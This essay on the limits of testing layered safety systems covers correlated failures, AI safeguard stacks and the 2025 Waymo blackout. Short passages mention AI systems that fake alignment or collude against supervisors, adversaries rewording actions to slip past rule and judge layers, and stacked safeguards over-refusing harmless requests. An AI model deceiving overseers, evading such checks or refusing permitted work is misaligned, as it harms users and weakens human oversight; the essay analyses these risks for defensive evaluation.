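# The limits of exhaustive testing for layered safety systems

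## What is a layered, fail-safe system, and what would it mean to test it completely?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously harm people. Examples include nuclear reactors, airliners, hospital wards and, more recently, driverless cars and chatbots that people turn to in distress. Engineers seldom rely on a single safeguard in such a system. They put several in a row, so that a harmful event has to get past all of them, and they choose a default, such as stopping or refusing, for when something goes wrong. Each safeguard is called a *layer*, and the whole arrangement is called a *layered defence* or, in nuclear engineering, *defence in depth*.

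Adding layers makes a failure less likely, but not impossible. A passed test is evidence about the situation the testers tried, and about other situations only to the extent that the tested one validly represents them. Both points are easy to forget when a system has four safeguards and has passed ten thousand tests.

AI developers have adopted the idea of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast it with an older hope of finding one technique reliable enough to use alone. They note that Google DeepMind appealed to defence in depth against deliberate misuse in a 2025 paper on its approach to safety, and that OpenAI listed it among its core safety principles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, go further. They argue that nobody understands the inside of a learned system well enough to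 vouch for it, so builders should surround it with simpler guards and make the safety of the whole system depend on the AI as little as possible. They concede that a guard that has to recognise other cars on the road usually needs machine learning too.

### The Swiss cheese model

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Some layers are machinery (alarms, physical barriers, automatic shutdowns), some are people, such as surgeons and pilots, and some are procedures. All of them have holes. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because another slice stops the hazard. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard reach a victim.

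Reason gives the holes two origins. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. At Chernobyl, for instance, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by the earlier decisions of designers, managers and writers of procedures, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a shift with too few staff. They can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. Reason thought that organisations could find latent conditions in advance and repair them. They are harder to find by testing, because a weakness may be present during every test but have no effect until a test also supplies the trigger.

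Several people contributed to the picture. According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigators, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese a few years later.

Reason describes the holes as "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", which readers who know only the static diagram will miss. A layer that passed its test on Monday may have a different hole by Thursday, after a software update or a change of staff.

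The drawing also makes the slices look like separate objects, whereas real layers affect one another. Larouzee and Le Coze collect other safety researchers' objections to this. Nancy Leveson complains that the model assumes independent barriers, and Sidney Dekker worries that people who think in separate parts will check the quality of each part and fail to consider the system as a whole. *Swiss cheese model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives an example in which a hurried technologist hangs an X-ray film backwards and a hurried surgeon does not notice, so the same hurry opens a hole in both slices. Layers show *correlated failure* when they miss the same cases more often than chance would predict. The value of an extra layer depends on how strong that correlation is.

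Larouzee and Le Coze find the critics partly unfair because their objections concern the simplified drawing of 2000. Some of Reason's diagrams from the 1990s included a separate path by which managers' decisions weaken the barriers directly. Reason himself said he never intended the Swiss cheese diagram as a scientific model that an experiment could refute. On this defence, it is useful because people from different trades can share it.

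It is unclear how far they do share it. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, showed the drawing without its labels to healthcare quality professionals and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew it well. Of these, 72% recognised a slice as a barrier that protects patients, but only 31% recognised a person's error as a hole. Asked how to make the system safer, 89% would plug a hole and 32% would add a slice, though both answers are right. The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers and nobody had validated the questionnaire. Still, the model seems more useful as an introduction than as a basis for detailed reasoning, and nobody should use it for calculations.

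### Failing safe, and failing without stopping

A system is *fail-safe* if, when it fails, it falls back to a state that its designers presume harmless. In a lift, for example, the tension of the cable holds the brakes off. If the cable breaks, the brakes grip the rails and hold the cabin in place, without anyone having to notice the fault. The system has still failed, however. Bloomfield and Rushby call a broken-down train that comes to a halt a "safe failure", as opposed to the unsafe failure of a crash, and they recognise that loss and recovery follow even a safe failure.

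Other machines cannot stop safely. A hospital ventilator must keep running when the mains power fails, so it switches to a battery. A system that keeps working through a fault is *fail-operational*. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), designers need this property wherever switching off does not immediately lead to a safe state.

Engineers have used these words loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found the car industry's definitions partly contradictory and proposed stricter ones. Take all the distinct faults that a system can suffer, and call any selection of them a fault combination, *f*. Then define the system's operability, *o(f)*, as follows:

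- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer does its job;
- *o(f)* = −1 in every other case.

A system is fail-safe for *f* when *o(f)* = 0. It is fail-operational when *o(f)* = 1 and it performs at least as well as expected of the fault-free system. It is fail-degraded when it still does its job safely but performs below that level, like an airliner flying on one of its two engines. It is fail-unsafe when *o(f)* = −1.

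Each label therefore applies to a particular fault combination. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and a label based on this assumption doesn't cover two faults occurring together. Stolte and colleagues note that even within the assumed range, a single uncovered combination invalidates the label for the whole system. Anyone who wants to call a whole system fail-safe has to know all its fault combinations, which they describe as "challenging to say the least".

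The label also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In one example, two electric motors steer a car together. Motor A develops a fault and goes limp, which is fail-safe for that motor, but whether the steering is still safe depends on motor B. If B can supply all the required force alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded.

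Stolte and colleagues define a *safe state* as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on the system's surroundings. A lift stopped between two floors endangers hardly anyone, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction may be in the path of cross traffic.

Regulations require an automated car that can no longer drive to carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", usually a stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, object that the least risky state available may still be riskier than society accepts. On a motorway, the hard shoulder is usually the best place to stop, and stopping in a traffic lane is usually unsafe. Stopping in a lane is less critical in slow urban traffic. Moving the car again is also dangerous, because the remote operator may lose the connection halfway or the faulty car may swerve into the next lane. They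 think the operator will sometimes have to choose between two unacceptable options. Their evidence is limited to two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, which covered five of the nearly thirty reasons for a stop that they had listed. It shows that such cases are plausible but does not establish how often they occur.

A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a stop is a refusal, which also may not always be safe. Refusing to explain how to make a poison is harmless, but sending a fixed refusal to someone who writes that they have just swallowed one may leave that person without help they urgently need.

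### An example: a chat assistant with four layers

An ordinary chat assistant might have four safety layers. First, an input filter, which is a small classifier, checks each message and blocks those it rates as harmful. Second, the language model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Third, an output filter checks the model's draft answer before the user sees it. Fourth, a routing rule sends risky-looking conversations to a human review queue, where the answer waits until a reviewer releases it. This last layer misses a case if the rule doesn't send it to the queue or if the reviewer approves a harmful answer. A harmful answer reaches the user only if all four layers miss. If a filter doesn't respond in time, the assistant sends a fixed refusal, which is its fail-safe default.

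A *factor* is one condition that can vary between situations. The assistant has ten:

| Factor | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the request | 10 | medicines, weapons, self-harm and seven others |
| Language | 20 | English, Hindi, Swahili and seventeen others |
| Framing | 4 | plain question, fiction, claimed professional need, hypothetical case |
| User group | 3 | adult, minor, verified professional |
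| Conversation length | 3 | single message, short exchange, long exchange |
| Tools available | 3 | none, web search, web search and code execution |
| Emotional state | 3 | calm, upset, in crisis |
| Input filter | 2 | normal, degraded |
| Output filter | 2 | normal, degraded |
| Human review queue | 2 | normal, degraded |

"Degraded" means that the layer still runs, but worse than usual, for example because a filter has fallen back to an older version or the queue is so long that reviewers rush. If each degradation counts as one fault, there are seven possible combinations of faults in the last three rows, besides the fault-free state. Anyone who calls the assistant fail-safe is making a claim about all seven.

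A *combination* is a particular setting of two or more factors, such as Swahili together with a degraded output filter. A *sensitive scenario* is a situation in which a wrong response can cause serious harm, such as the assistant talking to a user in crisis or a driverless car encountering a stopped school bus with children about to cross.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which the system fails, together with the conditions that cause it. In one failure mode, the assistant discloses a lethal dose when a user asks in Swahili and frames the request as fiction while the output filter is in its degraded state. In another, the system is too cautious and withholds emergency advice from a user in crisis because the input filter has blocked the word "overdose". Dung and Mai use the term for the condition alone, meaning any condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of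 failing.

### What a complete test would have to cover

A test puts the system into one situation, records the response and checks whether it was correct. The *test oracle* is whatever decides this, such as a rule, a person or another model. A *test suite* is a set of tests that a team runs together.

The oracle for the lift is trivial because the cabin either stays put or falls after the cable breaks. The assistant's responses are harder to judge. A good answer to a question about combining painkillers may be different for a nurse than for a user in crisis, and two clinicians may well disagree about what to tell the user in crisis. A model used as the oracle in twenty languages also makes errors of its own. When the oracle passes a bad response, the failure stays hidden, just as it would if nobody had run the test.

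The tester must also decide which part of the system to test. Sending harmful requests to the input filter alone tests only that filter. Whether harm reaches a user depends on all four layers and their condition at that moment, so some tests must run through the whole chain. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that complex systems often fail through unanticipated interactions among components that are each working correctly, and testing one component at a time will not reveal those interactions.

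Testing the assistant completely would mean, at the least, running all 518,400 full combinations in the table and judging each response correctly. Even then, the test would be complete only for the table, because one row of settings, such as a calm adult asking about medicines in Hindi, covers countless different messages. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can be refused once and answered the next time. To generalize from the messages tried to the rest, a tester needs some reason to believe that the system treats them alike. For a lift, mechanics provides that reason. For the assistant, the tester has to find out whether a refusal in English predicts what happens in Swahili.

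Somebody chose which factors to include in the table. It has no row for attached photographs or for messages that mix two languages, and the results don't show when a factor has been left out. Kröger and Brettin faced the same limit when they listed reasons for an automated car to stop. They included an entry for situations and combinations of events that are "beyond imagination" or that designers had excluded as too improbable. Designers can reconsider what they excluded, but they can't yet write tests for situations that nobody has imagined.

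## How much does each extra layer reduce the risk?

The usual argument for adding layers is that their miss rates multiply. A layer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and the *joint miss rate* of several layers is the share that all of them let through. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one technique's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The ten techniques together would then be far safer than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. But if the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten techniques fail in the same cases, so the joint miss rate is still 10% and using all ten is no safer than using one.

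If each of the chat assistant's four layers missed 10% of harmful cases, all four together would miss one in ten thousand assuming their misses were independent, or one in ten assuming they all missed the same cases. Testing the layers one at a time can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because each layer would miss 10% either way.

### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

AI alignment techniques are ways of training or designing an AI system so that it does not cause harm. Dung and Mai examined how correlated the failures of the available techniques are likely to be. They judged seven techniques against seven conditions in which each might fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability, a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, AI systems that collude against their supervisors, training that generalises dangerously to new situations, and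 a cost that developers decline to pay.

Three of the cheapest techniques have nearly the same weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A variant uses an AI rater instead. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three may fail under the same five conditions, and the AI-rater variant and weak-to-strong generalisation are also open to collusion. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a shared training pipeline and the shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Combining all three would therefore add little protection if one of those five conditions arose.

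Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter patterns in a model's internal activity. Only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both. It also threatens every other technique in the comparison except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. Scientist AI's main weakness is its cost.

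Dung and Mai describe their work as an "exploratory theoretical analysis", and they ran no experiment. Some of their verdicts are also doubtful. For instance, their text treats very high capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but their summary table marks the same entry as unclear. Even when two techniques share a failure mode, they may not miss the same cases. Both may be unreliable against deceptive systems and still catch different ones. Measuring how much the second technique adds requires counting the cases it catches that the first misses.

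### An exact formula for two layers

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the miss rates of two layers that check the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate exactly:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer scores 1 on a case it misses and 0 on a case it catches, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus *p*₁*p*₂, and the standard deviation of each score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). By definition, *ρ* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging this gives the formula. When *ρ* = 0, the joint miss rate is *p*₁*p*₂, as in the multiplication argument. A negative *ρ* means each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

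The table applies the formula to two pairs of equally good layers and gives joint misses per million harmful cases.

| Correlation *ρ* | Each layer misses 10% | Each layer misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 19,000 | 101 |
| 0.4 | 46,000 | 401 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible in most fields, roughly doubles the joint misses of the weaker pair and multiplies those of the stronger pair by a hundred. The product *p*₁*p*₂ shrinks much faster than the correlation term as the layers improve, so with very good layers nearly all the remaining risk comes from correlation.

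A small *ρ* can also mislead when the miss rates differ. Suppose one layer misses 5% of cases and a weaker layer misses 20%, including every case the first one misses. The weaker layer then adds nothing, yet *ρ* is only about 0.46, because layers with unequal miss rates cannot be perfectly correlated. With three or more layers, knowing *ρ* for every pair is not enough to calculate the joint miss rate, so testers have to count how often all the layers miss together.

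### Why layers miss the same cases

One reason layers fail together is a shared cause, like the hurry that led both the technologist and the surgeon to overlook a reversed X-ray. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists what AI components may have in common: training data, a base model, a vendor and its safety training, software tools and instructions, and the method and standard they use to check their work. Two companies with separate staff, management and money can meet an engineering standard's definition of independence while both license the same model. Ghanem points out that a human reviewer also loses independence from the machine by reading its result before forming an opinion. In the chat assistant, a reviewer who can see that an answer passed the output filter may well look at the answer less closely.

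Layers can also fail together without any such link, because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for computer programs. Their model gives every input *x* a difficulty *θ*(*x*), which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* defines as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs that different teams wrote without any contact both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

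joint failure rate = (average of *θ*)² + (variance of *θ*)

The first term is the result of multiplying the failure probabilities together. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so in this model independently developed versions fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. *θ* was only theoretical until *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* measured it on more than six thousand programs written to the same specification.

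The same calculation works for two filters in the chat assistant. Suppose one in ten harmful messages is so veiled that even a careful reader might not see its purpose. Each filter misses 55% of the veiled messages and 5% of the plain ones, or 10% overall. Within each group, the filters miss independently, so both miss 30.25% of the veiled messages and 0.25% of the plain ones, or 3.25% of the total. A tester who multiplied the two overall miss rates would have predicted 1%.

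Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs that teams deliberately build by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so each method has its own difficulty function. Ghanem gives the joint failure rate as the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the two difficulties, so a negative covariance makes the pair fail together less often than independent programs would. For example, the second filter could be a checker that looks only for dangerous doses in the draft answer. If it misses 1% of the veiled cases and 11% of the plain ones, it still misses 10% overall, but the two filters together miss only 0.55%.

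This gives designers a reason to prefer layers that work differently, but they have to be right about which cases are hard for each method. Littlewood and John Rushby later identified a special two-channel design in which multiplying probabilities is valid, because the second channel is simple enough that it may have no faults at all.

### Programs written separately

In *N-version programming*, several teams working separately write the same program from one specification. The finished versions run in parallel, and a voter accepts the majority's output. Software engineers once hoped that keeping the teams apart would make the versions fail independently, which the reliability gain depends on. Nancy Leveson, a critic of the Swiss cheese model, tested that assumption with John Knight.

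For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program, then ran each version on one million automated tests. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have by chance, as reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, according to their conclusion as quoted by Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. They restricted that conclusion to the particular problem their programmers had solved.

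One experiment on one problem cannot establish how large the correlation usually is. It did show that separating the programmers was not enough to make their programs fail independently, even when each of them did good work. The formula also suggests that shared mistakes matter most in very reliable programs, because the product of their failure rates is so small that a few shared mistakes outweigh it.

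Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) replaced the programmers with AI agents. The 48 accepted programs produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different programming languages or agents did not remove the similarity between the programs' failures. The researchers repeatedly traced the faults to a few weak points in the specification that all the programs shared. Majority voting still reduced failures considerably, so the redundancy was worthwhile, though less effective than the independence model predicted.

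### Fixed rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the correlation between safeguards for AI agents that can run commands or change files. One bad action can delete a company's database, so developers often check each proposed action before it runs. One layer of Yang's five-layer stack was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The other four were AI judges, general chat models that read the action and answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". Yang collected all five layers' verdicts on 1,119 test actions, 560 of which were labeled "block". A layer missed one of these 560 if it answered "allow" or "warn".

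| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Put into the two-layer formula, the first row gives a *ρ* of about 0.43 and the second a *ρ* just below zero.

Yang also converts each result into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed. The typical miss rate is the geometric mean *g* of the layers' separate rates. Since *n* independent layers would jointly miss *gⁿ* of the cases, solving for *n* gives:

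*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

The two judges together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, since ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = (−2.96) / (−2.25) ≈ 1.3. The second judge therefore adds roughly a third of an independent layer. The rules and the judge together are equivalent to 2.06 independent layers.

Each value of *n* should be compared with its lowest possible value, which is above 1 when the layers' miss rates differ. For example, if one layer misses 5% and another misses 20%, *n* is about 1.3 even when the second layer misses everything the first one does. The two judges had equal miss rates, so their lowest possible value was 1 and the comparison is fair.

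Using a second judge from another vendor made little difference. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges were worth between 1.26 and 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs from a single vendor. Yang could not determine how much of the correlation came from cases that are hard for every judge. His estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses.

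The miss rate depends on how "review" verdicts, which send an action to a human, are counted. One judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if every referral counted as a catch, but 9.8% if every referral counted as a miss. Yang's stack had no human reviewer, so the study doesn't show which figure is closer to the true miss rate. The chat assistant's routing rule raises the same problem.

The evidence for correlation among the judges is fairly strong. The correlation appeared for every pair in the pooled data, and again when Yang repeated the collection with fixed model versions. Some miss rates changed greatly in the repeat, with one judge going from 95 misses to 21 on an older version of the model. Testers who want to reuse a layer's miss rate therefore need to know which version produced it. This can be hard to establish. In part of the first collection, the provider substituted an older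 version of another judge without notice.

The evidence that rules and judges are nearly independent is weaker. Developers had tuned the rules on one group of Yang's test actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third group, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud services, the rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions. That group alone was too small to show whether rules and judges were less correlated than two judges were with each other. On another research team's set of dangerous commands, pairs of rules and judges fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang concludes only that he detected no correlation in the pooled data, and says that independence "was not established".

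Also, no adversary adapted to the safeguards during the study. An attacker who has learned the rules can word an action so that it matches none of them. Yang therefore warns against reading a value near two as protection against someone who looks for cases that both layers miss.

### Assembling the layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an adversary that adapts. They surrounded two chat models with seven safeguards and sent them 100 kinds of harmful request. They argue that researchers who study such stacks tend to confuse three questions:

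1. Can the same harmful requests get past each layer when the adversary works on each layer separately?
2. Do two layers miss the same message when both of them receive it?
3. How much gets through the whole stack when the adversary works on the whole stack?

The two-layer formula concerns how often both layers miss the same message, but someone deploying a system needs to know how often a message gets past the assembled layers. Whether both layers are vulnerable to the same request is easiest to study, but does not determine either answer. Two layers can be vulnerable to the same request without missing the same message, because one wording may get past only the first layer and another only the second. Assembling the layers may also change the result in either direction, because an early layer can alter what a later one receives.

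Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the measured share of requests that got past a stack of safeguards with a prediction, the share that had got past every safeguard in the stack when each was tested separately. They used six layers and left out the strongest safeguard, a separate classifier, because it blocked so many requests that the comparison could have shown little difference.

| Model | Strongest single layer lets through | Predicted for all six | Measured for all six |
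|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |

On Llama-2, the stack let through almost five times as many requests as its layers' separate results predicted, and it did no better than its best layer alone. On Vicuna, the extra layers helped, but less than half as much as predicted. The prediction already allowed for requests that tend to defeat every layer. Multiplying the six layers' separate rates, which ignores that tendency, would have given about 14% for Vicuna.

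Several of the six layers hardly acted. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every layer on the same 800 messages with Vicuna, two blocked none and always returned the model's own answer. Their misses had a correlation of exactly 1 only because neither layer did anything. A tester can detect this by running the unprotected model on the same messages and comparing the results.

The overlap between the layers was also hard to attribute to the layers themselves. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search for harmful answers three times against Vicuna with no safeguards. Outcomes from any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than measurement noise. Excluding the strong classifier, how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model accounted for 71% of the correlation between layers on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. Eckhardt and Lee's model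 implies such an effect, since requests that are hard to stop are hard for every layer.

In the first round of tests on Vicuna, the strong classifier let through only 3%. Against a different kind of adversary, which made far fewer attempts, it let through 19%. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that measurements of a layer's strength and its correlation with other layers apply only to the combination of stack, model and adversary tested. A developer who calculates a joint miss rate from figures measured under different attacks may be wrong by any amount.

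The percentages are not reliable estimates for current products, because both models date from 2023 and are small by today's standards. The study also covered only single messages, not long conversations or agents. The distinction between the three questions is logical, so it also applies to newer models.

### False refusals

Adding layers tends to make a system refuse more harmless requests, because any one layer can block a good answer. Four independent layers that each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests would together refuse 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Correlation between layers helps here, because layers that refuse the same harmless requests refuse fewer in total.

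Alotaibi and Ahmed found this overlap when they tested the seven safeguards on Vicuna one at a time. In a set of 100 harmless requests, at least one safeguard refused each of 60 requests. If the safeguards had refused independently, the total would have been 81. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. The researchers attribute these 23 refusals to layers that change how the model generates its answer. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused all but two. Without safeguards, the model had refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second.

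A stack that refuses this often is useless as a product. It could also be unsafe, because some refusals withhold help that a person in danger needs. Deciding whether to add a layer therefore means weighing its drawbacks against its benefits, and testers can't reliably estimate either from the layers' separate results.

### Is a correlated layer still worth adding?

One might conclude from all this that correlated layers are pointless. Alotaibi and Ahmed reject that conclusion. If a second layer checks the same inputs as the first, it reduces the joint miss rate by:

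*p*₁ × (1 − the probability that the second layer misses a case, given that the first has missed it)

A second layer reduces the risk whenever it catches anything that the first misses. In Yang's data, one judge missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, and a second judge caught 30 of those. This halved the number of harmful actions that got through, but an independent judge with the same miss rate, as the multiplication argument assumes, would have caught about 53.

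The condition can fail, however. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, and none let through less than its stronger member alone. Adding the second layer in any of these pairs would use more computing and might cause more false refusals, with no measurable gain in protection.

The best layer to add is often not the one with the lowest miss rate. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted how many actions an extra layer would catch that all three had missed. With referrals to a human counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 across the four groups, while the remaining judge caught 22. Even a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught nine. Conversely, one improvement to the rules lowered their own miss rate but caught nothing that the stack wasn't already catching.

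Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms and then measuring the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed agree about measuring the stack but are more sceptical about choosing layers this way, because their correlations were too noisy to show which safeguards would complement each other. Measuring the stack becomes harder as it improves, because there are fewer misses to count. Yang's full stack of rules and four judges missed only two of the 560 harmful actions, so the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

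## How can safeguards that each work as designed produce a failure together?

A layered system can also fail when every layer works as designed. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the road. Each car followed a cautious rule for dark signals, could ask a human when in doubt, and by default stood still until the answer came. These safeguards made sense for a single car, but together they left cars standing at junctions, where they held up buses, firefighters and an ambulance.

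### The San Francisco power cut

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In some cases it also asks a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the reply. The agents usually answer promptly, according to Waymo's (2026) written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. The timeline below combines Waymo's account with the city's, which comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

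| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark. By Waymo's account, its cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo's own facilities lose power, and it starts to recall some cars. City dispatchers begin to call its hotline for emergency services. |
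| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume, and replies slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stationary Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of driverless cars causing trouble than at any other time that day. |

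The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post Waymo published three days later. Waymo did not say how many of these crossings needed a human's confirmation, so the figure can't show how well the cars would have handled the signals without human help.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and somebody had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as traffic jams. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, probably mistook stops for cars when it later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, since there were only 829 cars.

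City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports, but it admits that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

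The two accounts don't fully agree. Waymo dates the trouble from about 5 pm, but one of its cars was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm. The city doesn't say why that car had stopped. At a conference with the regulator in January, a Waymo representative described a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

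### The assumption that broke

Waymo's remote agents could handle requests that arrived at scattered times, but not a large number at once. Suppose that in an imaginary fleet, 800 cars share 20 agents, each request takes one minute to answer, and each moving car asks for help once every 100 minutes on average. About eight requests then arrive per minute, and the agents could answer 20. If the cars ask independently, fewer than one request in a thousand waits for a free agent.

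If a power cut makes each moving car request help four times as often, up to 32 requests arrive per minute, but the agents can still answer only 20. The queue grows until about 280 cars, more than a third of the fleet, are blocking the road while they wait for an agent. The cars still moving are then too few to overload the agents. Requests per moving car have only quadrupled, but the typical wait has risen from nothing to about 14 minutes.

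These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote operators it has, but the same thing happens in any queue. A test with one car, or one run during a power cut that darkens a few junctions, uses the same driving rule but never fills the queue. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and that they worked well during smaller outages. It now accepts that they no longer matched the size of its fleet.

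Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. Returning cars still had to drive to the depot, presumably past some of the same dark signals. Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about individual blocked streets, and at 8:24 pm she confirmed that all the places he had listed were clear, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

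Fortune (2025) reported that the scale of the disruption concerned Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety. He blamed an "operational management failure" in handling so many cars that needed help at the same time, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Blasting News later summarised him as saying that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

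Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that authorities need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Her view is compatible with Koopman's. If the weak point was a management decision about staffing or when to stop, a regulator who examines only the car's driving will not find it.

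### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator that it now receives an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can react sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in that region then have more information about why the signals are dark and send fewer confirmation requests. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo said it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

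Marking a region reduces the demand on the human layer by removing some of its checks. This is reasonable if the agents nearly always approved the crossing. If they sometimes prevented a dangerous one, Waymo has accepted a little more risk at each junction to avoid blocking the city's streets. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true without knowing how often the agents refused.

The marker also helps only when the cause is a power cut. An earthquake or a sudden road closure could produce just as many requests. The SFMTA therefore asked the regulator to require emergency plans that cover all kinds of disasters and grow with the fleet. Waymo had argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator's rule-making needed to address. The regulator's staff asked Waymo for more information, and in May 2026 the company supplied its procedures for rider safety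 during operational disruptions, according to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026).

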